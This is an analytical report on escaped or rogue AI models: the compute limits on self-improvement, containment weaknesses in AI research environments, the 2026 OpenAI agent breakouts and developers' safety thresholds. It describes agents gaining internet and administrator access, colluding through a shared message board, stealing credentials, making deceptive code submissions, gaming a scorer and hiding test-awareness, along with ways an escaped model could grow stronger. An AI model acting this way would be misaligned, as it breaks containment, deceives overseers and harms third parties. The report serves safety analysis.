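In the growth model, the pace of progress depends on research effort raised to the power λ. Suppose an escaped model has 1% of the computing power of the laboratory it came from. It starts with the same software, so it can run 1% as many AI researchers. If λ is 0.8:

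speed compared with the laboratory = 0.01^0.8 ≈ 0.025, or about 1/40

If the laboratory needs six months to double the efficiency of its software, the escaped model needs about 20 years. If λ is 0.4 instead, the escaped model works at 0.01^0.4, or about 1/6, of the laboratory's speed, and the doubling takes 38 months. When λ is low, extra researchers add little, so having fewer of them slows the escaped model less.

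| Share of the laboratory's computing power | First doubling if λ = 0.8 | First doubling if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 10% | 38 months | 15 months |
| 1% | 20 years | 38 months |
| 0.1% | 126 years | 8 years |

The outsider would need 42% of the laboratory's computing power to work at even half the laboratory's speed if λ is 0.8, or 18% if λ is 0.4.

The right-hand column holds only if λ is low because researchers duplicate one another's work. If a λ of 0.8 behaves like 0.4 only because chips for experiments are scarce, the shortage slows the outsider too. With 1% of the researchers and 1% of the experiments, its effort is 1% of the laboratory's, and the doubling again takes 20 years.

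One per cent is also a lot of computing power for a model with no sponsor. If the laboratory had a million chips, the escaped model would need 10,000. Renting them at the H100 prices above would cost $220 million to $350 million a year.

The calculation favors the escaped model in one respect, because it assumes that AI does all the research in both places. In 2026 the laboratories also had thousands of human researchers, while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed to complete original projects alone. Nobody has checked whether one value of λ holds across a hundredfold difference in effort, so the 20-year estimate could be wrong by a large factor. Even so, the error would have to be very large for an escaped model to keep up with its old laboratory.

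### What could make it faster

More chips would help most. With a λ of 0.8, increasing the escaped model's share from 1% to 10% would shorten the first doubling from 20 years to 38 months. But hijacked machines would be scattered, and the chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. The hijacked machines would therefore be better suited to running separate copies or small experiments than to training a large successor.

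Human allies could supply what the model lacks. A person with a registered company can pass identity checks, sign a lease and buy chips. Allies could also help choose research directions, since the agents of 2026 were weak at this. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, some rogue AIs join online groups of people and AIs that work on AI development, and others get past identity checks by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening people. But if an ally provides thousands of chips, the danger is much the same as if that person had stolen the weights.

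Training also takes less computation over time, even for someone who does no research, because developers publish many of their methods. Suppose the laboratory trains its largest model on 100,000 chips for three months. An outsider with 1,000 chips would need 25 years for the same run. If published methods halved the required computation every eight months, the run would need 1/64 as much after four years, and the outsider could finish it in less than five months. By then many other people could do the same, so the outsider would have a more capable model but no lead over them.

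The quickest way for an escaped model to gain better abilities might be to download a newer open-weight model. Open-weight models lag frontier models by about four months on average, so one as good as the escaped model would soon be available, and better ones would follow. But this wouldn't be self-improvement, since the newer model would have its own goals. The escaped model could use the newer one as a tool, but this would be risky because the newer one might be more capable.

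Fine-tuning takes much less computation than a new training run. If it took a thousandth of the computation in the example above, an outsider with 1,000 chips could finish in about nine days. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, rogue AIs can improve themselves only through fine-tuning and better agent programs, and these AIs remain well behind the leading laboratories. That seems a reasonable guess, because although fine-tuning can greatly improve a particular skill, gains from changing only the last stage of training, or only the program around the model, will probably run out sooner than gains from better training as a whole.

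Short runs are also more likely to finish. Suppose that each month investigators have a 10% chance of finding and closing the site where the model is training. A nine-day run would have about a 97% chance of finishing without interruption. The full training run in the example, which would take 30 months on 10,000 chips at today's efficiency, would have about a 4% chance. The model could save its progress and resume elsewhere, but it would first have to find another 10,000 connected chips. Even if it had spread out its copies to make them harder to eliminate, it would have to gather chips in one place to train a large successor, which would make them easier to notice.

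An unauthorised copy inside the developer's own data centre would not face this shortage. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small group of agents running autonomously without humans knowing.

### Would a misaligned model build a successor it couldn't align?

An escaped model with enough chips would still face the problem Leike raised, that a retrained version might not share its goals. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AI systems able to improve themselves would therefore have good reason not to. "Want" in the title is shorthand, since the argument requires only that a system act as if it had goals.

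People worry about powerful AI for three main reasons. A capable system could have almost any goal, most goals would give it an incentive to gather resources and resist shutdown, and nobody knows how to reliably give it the right goal. Salib, a law professor, points out that these reasons apply equally when an AI creates the system.

If an AI trained its successor on the same reward that it was trained on, the successor might still end up with a different goal. Training often produces a goal that only resembles the reward, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib describes, a game rewarded an agent for opening chests, but keys were scarce, and the agent learned to collect keys. In a new version with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

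Suppose a system trained to make paper clips has instead learned to pursue bending metal. It uses the same reward to train a more capable successor, which finds that casting clips scores better than bending them and comes to pursue casting. The successor is better at making paper clips, but it is also a powerful rival for the metal that the first system would bend. The first system can't copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of weights in a form that nobody yet knows how to read.

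Salib concludes that the outcome depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning its successors.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Salib's initial rating of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk comes first | Holds back until it can align a successor | Low |
| Self-improvement, then recognising the risk, then alignment | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
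| Self-improvement, then alignment, then recognising the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| Alignment comes first | Improves as soon as it is able to | High |

He expects AI to recognise the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and only later solve alignment. To recognise the risk, an AI needs some awareness of its own situation. To improve itself, it also needs cutting-edge research skill. If he is right, and if AI systems made the decision, progress would stall for a time at roughly human level.

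Models inside a company don't decide whether to work on their successors. Developers already use them to help build the next ones, whether or not that would serve the models' goals. Salib's argument is stronger for an escaped model with no sponsor, which would have to start the work itself. Even then, it offers people only a delay, because a system that solved alignment could make successors that share its own goals, and those goals could be just as bad for people as before.

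The argument is also weaker for improvements that don't involve retraining. A model could write itself better tools, run more copies or move to faster chips without changing its weights. Salib replies that copies might compete with one another. If the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy would want the metal for itself. But a model could limit this danger by running copies only for short tasks and then deleting them. Salib accepts that faster hardware is a lower-risk route, though he thinks people would be more likely to notice the work involved, which might include building a chip factory.

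The shortage of chips would limit most of these safer routes for an escaped model. More copies and faster hardware both require more computing power. Better tools and a better agent program require very little, so they are the improvements a cautious model on its own would be most likely to make, but they are probably also the most limited.

Some escaped models might retrain themselves without considering the risk, much as people have continued to build AI systems they don't know how to align. If several models were loose, those that retrained themselves successfully could become more capable than those that held back. Salib argues that AI systems could agree among themselves not to improve, because results in game theory suggest that they can cooperate more easily than people can. However, the agreement would also have to bind any model that didn't recognise the risk.

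An escaped model might build a more capable successor even if it understood the risk that the successor wouldn't share its goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has a 5% chance of achieving its goal as it is, because someone will probably shut it down first, and that a successor with the same goal would have a 50% chance. Building the successor is the better bet if it is more than 10% likely to share the goal. If the original were secure and had a 45% chance on its own, the successor would have to be more than 90% likely to share the goal. An effective campaign to shut down escaped models would leave them less time and fewer chips, but it would also give any that survived more reason to gamble on a successor that might not share their goal.

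## Why a model that does AI research is harder to contain

A research model inside the company gets chips, code and data as part of its job, all of which an escaped model would have to find for itself. Research work makes a model harder to contain because it gives the model far more access than a chatbot has and produces more output than people can check, even if Leike was right that research skill itself adds little to a model's chance of leaving. A research model may also help write the software that contains it and train the model that replaces it.

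### Access comes with the job

To compare two orderings of the training data, an agent has to change the training code, install software, start two training runs on the company's cluster of chips, and load the finished models to test them. Each step requires permission to use a system outside the agent's sandbox, and a flaw in any of those systems could let the agent escape.

OpenAI describes this compromise in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. The company wanted to give its agents a usable computer, with a command line, a browser and the ability to install software, while controlling their network access separately. To keep the sandboxes off the public internet, it had agents install software from an internal package store, which fetched packages from the internet. An agent that could misuse the store could therefore use its internet connection.

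Research also tends to run with fewer safeguards than commercial products. OpenAI's research workloads often lack the filters it applies to customers, partly because a filter would hide what a model can do in a test. The company had long monitored its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but mainly in internal coding assistants rather than research workloads.

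Some research, such as fine-tuning a model or examining its internals, requires loading the weights. After the July attack, OpenAI moved the weights of the main model involved into restricted storage and removed copies from their "original research locations". Researchers routinely move such files between machines, so a theft might be harder to distinguish from ordinary work on a research cluster than on a system that only serves customers. A company could let agents request experiments without giving them access to the weights, but an agent that debugs the training software may need more access.

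### More work than people can read

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much text a large workforce of AI researchers would produce:

10,000 agents × 1,000 tokens a second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10^12 tokens a day

A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week could read about 10^8 words a day, averaged over the week, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the agents' output. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and the number of agents grows at the same rate, that share falls to about a millionth after four years.

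A thousand tokens a second is fast for a single agent, but even at 50 tokens a second each, the agents would write almost 400 times as much as a thousand people could read. Managers don't read everything their departments write, but random spot checks work badly at these ratios. If signs of sabotage appear in 100 places and reviewers see one ten-thousandth of the text, they have about a 1% chance of finding even one.

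A company would therefore need AI systems to pick out or summarise what people should see. Lermen points out that a monitor reading the chain of thought can miss reasoning that the model doesn't write down. AI researchers that are trying to make models more efficient might adopt designs that reason without words. People also tend to stop double-checking an automated process after it has worked well a few times, and frequent false alarms make them less attentive.

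The three outside investigators of the July attack had the same problem. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits.

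Sol's analysis was often unreliable. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Another Sol agent, asked to check, suggested that the first had overstated the problem. METR saw no evidence that Sol was lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

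### When AI writes the code that contains it

The barriers around a model are largely software, including permissions, network rules and monitoring programs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Unless a company keeps AI away from its security code, its models help write the software that contains them.

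This could weaken the barriers without any sabotage. A model that overlooks a certain kind of flaw when it writes code may also overlook it when it reviews code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known online as roon, who wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output. He thought people were still reading the code as recently as one or one and a half model generations earlier.

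A few remarks by employees don't show how common this is. Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line. This could mean that the code is cleaner, but it could also mean that reviewers are overstretched.

The proposed remedy is the comprehension audit, which resembles a thesis defense. Independent auditors inside the company choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and question the people responsible for it, who have to explain it without help from AI. They need a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it, and good familiarity with the main findings. They don't have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field generally understands.

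The team must collectively understand every key aspect, though no single person has to know everything. If they fail, work on that contribution and any release that depends on it stops until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release models and has to roll back affected releases.

The proposal's main advantage is that it defines when to stop development. Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude "leads" doesn't establish what share would be too high. A person can also supervise and approve such work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI that requires proof of understanding before development continues.

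An audit of selected work would probably catch a team that has stopped following what its agents do. It is less likely to catch a carefully hidden flaw, because the auditors might not select the work that contains it and the team might misunderstand that work without realizing it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat audits as a complement to technical controls on what agents can do.

### Less time for security to catch up

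Lermen combines two trends to estimate how fast effective compute is growing. Physical computing capacity doubles about every seven months, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. Together, these trends double effective compute about every 3.7 months (1 / (1/7 + 1/8)). Over an 18-month security project, effective compute would therefore grow about 28-fold. A model's ability to break out doesn't rise in proportion to effective compute, but a defence designed for today's models could easily be out of date by the end of the project, even before automated research speeds up progress further.

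AI can speed up security work too. A break-in attempt has a clear result, which makes it a good task for an AI system, and OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in its research environments. But other defences, such as replacing hardware or vetting staff, can't speed up nearly as much. A company also has to apply a fix everywhere, because an agent needs to find only one route that the company missed.

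On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed a route that agents had used to take over the package store. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

### Influence on the next model

A research model can have lasting effects without copying its weights. It might write training data for its successor, grade the successor's answers or design the successor's safety tests. If it introduces a flaw, through sabotage or by mistake, protecting its weights won't remove the flaw. Bodkin and colleagues warn that once a flaw has reached a trained model, it may be undetectable, and fixing it means retraining.

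A model trained under weak containment can also learn to break out, without anyone planning it. OpenAI found that one agent, asked during training to recreate a software library, got into the area that held the original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, and rewards strengthen whatever behaviour led to them. This kind of unsanctioned probing became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack. OpenAI had also trained that model during a period when agents could reach the internet through the package store.

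Agents can also help later agents break out through the files they leave behind, even when the later agents run a different model. On 19 July, for example, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator rights.

Tests of the new model may not reveal what it has picked up. Lermen cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity showed signs of recognising a test in 29% of transcripts, while it mentioned this in its written reasoning in about 1%. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. METR's investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's research model would have influenced later models, for example by generating their training data.

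### The breakouts of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face was one of several breakouts from OpenAI's research environment.

| Date | What the agents were doing | Barrier that failed | How OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Ordinary training tasks | The package store gave agents access to the internet | An internal team saw it in late May |
| 26 June to 5 July | A hacking test | Agents gained administrator rights over the store | An alert on 27 June, then an outage |
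| 8 to 13 July | A hacking test | New flaws let agents reach the internet, then Hugging Face | By linking a later alert to Hugging Face's public disclosure |
| 19 July | Hacking tests | Agents took over machines beneath their sandboxes, then a wider cluster | A monitoring alert the same day |

OpenAI had several chances to stop the July attack. On 27 June, the staff on call traced the alert to the hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the package store, but the leaders of incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

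Even then, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). After Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, when its investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company.

The attack came out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and return a piece of data, the flag, as proof. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had used the package store as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

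METR found that the agents carried out the attack mainly to get information about the program that scored them. OpenAI had first described it as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. The version OpenAI used had no such check, so submitting the flags would have earned full marks.

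OpenAI's report does not describe any copying of OpenAI's model weights. The agents took material from Hugging Face that included credentials, private data and four private code repositories. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

Anthropic's models attacked three companies during a hacking exercise without having to break out of their sandbox, because it was still connected to the internet. Such an attack doesn't move the attacking model's weights.

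OpenAI had another breakout in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried another company's chatbot, and that OpenAI then stopped the run. The report did not mention copied weights. There have been many less prominent cases. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

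### How much hacking tests resemble research

A hacking test is in some ways a poor guide to research work. It tells the agent to attack something, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such attempts. Unlike most research, it also has a definite answer to find. Some of the tasks were impossible. In OpenAI's own trials, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

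But the breakouts in May began with ordinary work. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it couldn't reach, so it tried and failed to get internet access through the package store. Another needed a missing protein database and left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Missing files and broken software are common in research too. OpenAI says that at the scale of its training runs, it is difficult to ensure every task can be solved as intended.

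The main model in the attack also had qualities that developers want in an AI researcher. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' research experiment lacked persistence, and developers will presumably try to correct this. In OpenAI's tests, however, agents that were allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

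The agents in July organised their cheating like a research project. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget, and the second sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. This is a reason to doubt Leike's view that research skill adds little to the chance of escape, because planning and running experiments also helps an agent find weaknesses in the systems around it. The agents were still poor researchers in one respect, since they spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist.

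### A warning or a badly built test?

The July attack could be a preview of what stronger research models will do, or mostly the result of bad engineering. Some evidence points to bad engineering. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, quoted in The Stack, thought the agents didn't need access to the package store. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and agent program from its commercial products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

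People also described the attack in human terms, which made it sound more deliberate than it may have been. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a researcher who compared the agents' situation to a student's, and wrote of an agent that found the keys to the "teacher's house". The agents' reasoning contained lines such as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A model trained on human writing can produce such a line without feeling excitement or wanting freedom. On this view, the agents were trying to get a high score, and the test gave some of them no honest way to get one.

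That explains much of what happened, but some agents volunteered for experiments that put their own scores at risk, which doesn't fit with pursuing only their own tasks. An OpenAI researcher suggested that they might have carried over a habit of collaborating from training. If so, repairing the broken tasks would remove only one cause of the attack.

Better safeguards would help, but with this many agents even rare failures matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that commercial safeguards cut the share of agents that break the rules from one in 20 to one in 2,000. In a batch of 20,000 agents, ten would still break them. In July, a single agent started the main message board, and more than 50 were using it within hours.

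The engineering faults are real, but the attack is still relevant to stronger models because research environments will always have some faults, and a more capable agent is likely to find more of them. The incidents don't show how quickly the danger grows with ability, because the agents had different tasks, safeguards and permissions.

### What the breakouts leave open about full escape

The models ran on OpenAI's machines throughout the attack. The agents took over a sandbox that another company's customer had rented, and used it to run commands and reach the internet. None is known to have run a copy of its own model there, so the attack didn't test whether a model could keep itself running outside OpenAI's machines.

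The way the attack faded also shows how much the agents depended on their developer. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of them stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply, a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. An escaped model running on other people's computers would not have stopped when OpenAI's processes did.

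On 19 July, agents came closer to being able to start an unauthorised copy of a model inside OpenAI, because they had gained control of a cluster and access to credentials for some of the company's cloud services. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six pods, or units of running software, that agents had created. OpenAI doesn't say that any of the pods contained a model.

It is also unclear whether the agents would have taken the weights if they could. Copying them wouldn't have raised a test score, and METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have caused worse harm in other circumstances. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", as most of their attempts to falsify records were aimed at the automated scorer. A research agent might handle weights as part of an assigned task,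 so it could copy them to the wrong place without trying to escape.

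## Research-ability thresholds in developers' safety policies

Developers have to decide how well to contain an agent before it can break out. They try to do this by setting capability thresholds, but they define dangerous research ability in very different ways.

The main texts are the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Meta's 2025 framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not research ability.

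| Developer and threshold | What counts as dangerous | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model that helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent, or by a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security for this level |
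| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Recommended security around RAND's SL3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | A model that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost | Recommended security around SL4 |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubled pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation | Anthropic plans security research, monitoring, alignment assessments and public reports, and recommends security around SL4 for the whole industry |
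| Meta | No research threshold | Nothing specific to research |

Some of these thresholds are based on what a model can do, and others on how fast AI progress becomes. A company can test whether a model could do a research engineer's job before putting it to work, but can observe faster progress only afterwards. Anthropic sets its pace threshold at twice the previous pace and OpenAI at five times, while DeepMind gives no figure. A company improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated Anthropic was, would be close to Anthropic's threshold but less than halfway to OpenAI's.

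Only OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt to development, and only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. Its High level requires only better security, which makes sense if the main worry about a very good research assistant is that somebody will steal it.

### Ratings at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, as High for cyberattacks but rated it below High for self-improvement. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of the company's research levels. Both companies have since released stronger models and made bigger claims about how those models contribute to research.

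OpenAI's "automated research intern" comes close to the High description, but people still had to step in on more than half of its longer successful tasks. A mid-career engineer would probably need less help. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI defines High by the total benefit to its researchers. An assistant that often needs help could still provide that benefit if it costs little to run and works all day.

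Google's position is harder to judge. Kavukcuoglu described something very like the acceleration level when he credited recursive self-improvement with faster development of Gemini 4. But he didn't say how large the speed-up was, and DeepMind's wording doesn't include a figure, so outsiders can't tell whether "substantially" applies.

### Anthropic's thresholds before the rewrite

Anthropic has changed its AI research threshold more than once. Its older policies tied each threshold to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a standard for security and safe use that Anthropic had to meet. In March 2025 it split the research threshold in two, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept both parts.

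A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, designed to stop theft by non-state attackers. It also had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level.

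Anthropic's AI R&D-5 threshold was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with gains in efficiency. A model with this ability required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states, and Anthropic expected that it might need more. Anthropic also expected to write another affirmative case.

If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. To make this manageable, the company chose an easier test that would rule out both research thresholds at once. A model that couldn't complete a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours was surely not an automated researcher.

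By early 2026 that test was no longer very useful, because the best models could do many tasks of that length. Anthropic (2026) decided on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. The report covered some of what an affirmative case would, although the company had not declared the threshold crossed.

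ASL-3, the security standard attached to AI R&D-4, also had a gap that matters for research models. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring it to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Employees with deep access are among the people more likely to steal a research model, and an agent that runs experiments on the company's cluster has some of the same access.

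### The rewrite of February 2026

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the most significant update so far. They write that the old policy set out the protections needed at each level of ability and committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't provide them.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
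|---|---|---|
| Automating an entry-level researcher | A threshold of its own, AI R&D-4 | No separate threshold |
| Security at "dramatic acceleration" | At least ASL-4, required | Around SL4, recommended to the industry; Anthropic plans research projects on security |
| Argument that misaligned models won't cause a catastrophe | Affirmative case, required at AI R&D-4 and expected at AI R&D-5 | Recommended to the industry; Anthropic assesses its own models and reports the results |
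| Pausing | Required if safeguards fall short | Permitted, with separate commitments that depend on what competitors do |
| Public reporting | Key documents, with sensitive details removed | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review at this threshold |

Reporting is now the firmest of these duties. The security projects and monitoring come largely from a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as a set of public goals it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. Anthropic used to require security against attacks by states, but now only recommends it and says it can't promise to follow that recommendation alone.

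Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the careless developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a reasonable argument about pausing but a weaker one about security, because a developer that protects its weights better makes theft from itself less likely whatever its rivals do. The argument still has some force for security, since protection helps less if a thief can steal an equally good model from someone else, and security work costs money and slows research. But it doesn't explain why a company should treat pausing and security alike.

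The security level Anthropic suggests doesn't match its goal. Anthropic wants developers to show that theft of the weights won't help even teams backed by the strongest states, and suggests that security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" would probably be enough. But stealing an automated AI researcher could easily be one of those states' top-priority operations, which only SL5 is meant to stop. Anthropic does say that the requirement depends on which attackers are plausible, and that countries bound by a credible safety regime needn't count as threats to one another's weights, but no such regime exists.

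Anthropic has partly replaced AI R&D-4 with a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers models that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The recommended measures include code review, monitoring and limits on internal access. The new threshold fits the problems of 2026 better than a test of whether a model could replace a junior employee, because a model can do damage inside a company without being able to do anyone's whole job.

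### What it means to double the pace

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described the research threshold as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress in AI capabilities or more productive researchers. In April, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant faster progress in capabilities.

In Anthropic's example, AI would have to triple the pace of software progress to double the pace of progress as a whole. In an ordinary year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If the company's computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three ordinary years' worth (3 × 3 × 3).

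In the growth model, tripling the pace of software progress takes about four times the research effort if λ is 0.8 (3^(1/0.8) ≈ 3.9) and about 16 times if λ is 0.4. Doubling every researcher's productivity would fall well short in both cases. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October, if accurate, would be enough if λ is 0.8 but not if it is 0.4.

The policy also requires the pace to be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has achieved without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

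How much a model speeds up its developer is only an indirect guide to how much it would help a thief. Suppose human review limits the developer to 1.5 times its old pace. The same model could speed up a thief who skips review by much more, so losing it might be dangerous long before the developer's progress doubles. A thief with few chips, however, might gain little from a model that had doubled the developer's pace. Ideally, a security threshold would depend on the model's ability and the resources of likely thieves. Anthropic's alternative test, whether models could replace its whole research staff, is closer to this, but only a very capable model would meet it.

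### The determination of November 2026

In a filing that described its business and risks to investors, required because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic first announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant passage with the company's other statements. The table below also draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and on an estimate from the Opus 5.5 card, as reported by thezvi.

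| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report | Leading indicators point to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 system card | The model speeds up research in line with current trends, and the risk is low |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 system card | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 26 October | Share-offering filing | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
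| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model doesn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true. The card's rating applies to a single model. In the filing, Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on its observations of current models. The policy allows this, because a doubling meets the threshold whether the company observes it or expects it. In a hypothetical case, a company is progressing at 1.8 times its old pace and expects its next model to raise that to 2.2. It can truthfully report that its current model doesn't meet a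 threshold of 2 but that the company does.

Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, objects to the card's conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but accepts Anthropic's other main risk judgements about the model, including that it hadn't reached the more serious of two biological-weapons thresholds. Only days before, METR had put the acceleration at about 1.9 times. That doesn't prove the card wrong, because the figure is just under two and describes a company. The objection is still fair, because when a threshold depends on the pace of a whole company, readers can learn little from one model's rating about whether the company has crossed it. Someone who read only the card would have come away with the wrong impression.

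Little happened immediately. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. ETV Bharat reported that, a few days before the filing, McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress and where the company stood against its policy.

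The policy doesn't require a pause at this point. Under version 2.2, a finding of dramatic acceleration would have required security against theft by states. Under version 3.4, the same finding calls for the plans in the table. Anthropic had finished at least one of them in October, when its internal search for ways around its safeguards outperformed the search by paid outsiders. But Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that this work concerned filters against chemical and biological weapons, and those filters don't stop anyone from copying the weights.

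### Evidence that arrives late

Anthropic warned investors that much of its evidence about acceleration comes from lagging indicators. A test score measures a finished model, and the research behind that model took place months earlier. If a company needs six months of scores to be sure that its pace has doubled, by then it will have made a year's worth of progress at its old pace. If someone stole a model during those months, the company would still have been protecting it under its old rules.

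RAND thought that some defences against the most capable states could take years to build, so a company that starts building them when it crosses the threshold could be years late. The company would have to set the threshold early enough to leave time for construction, or start building before reaching it.

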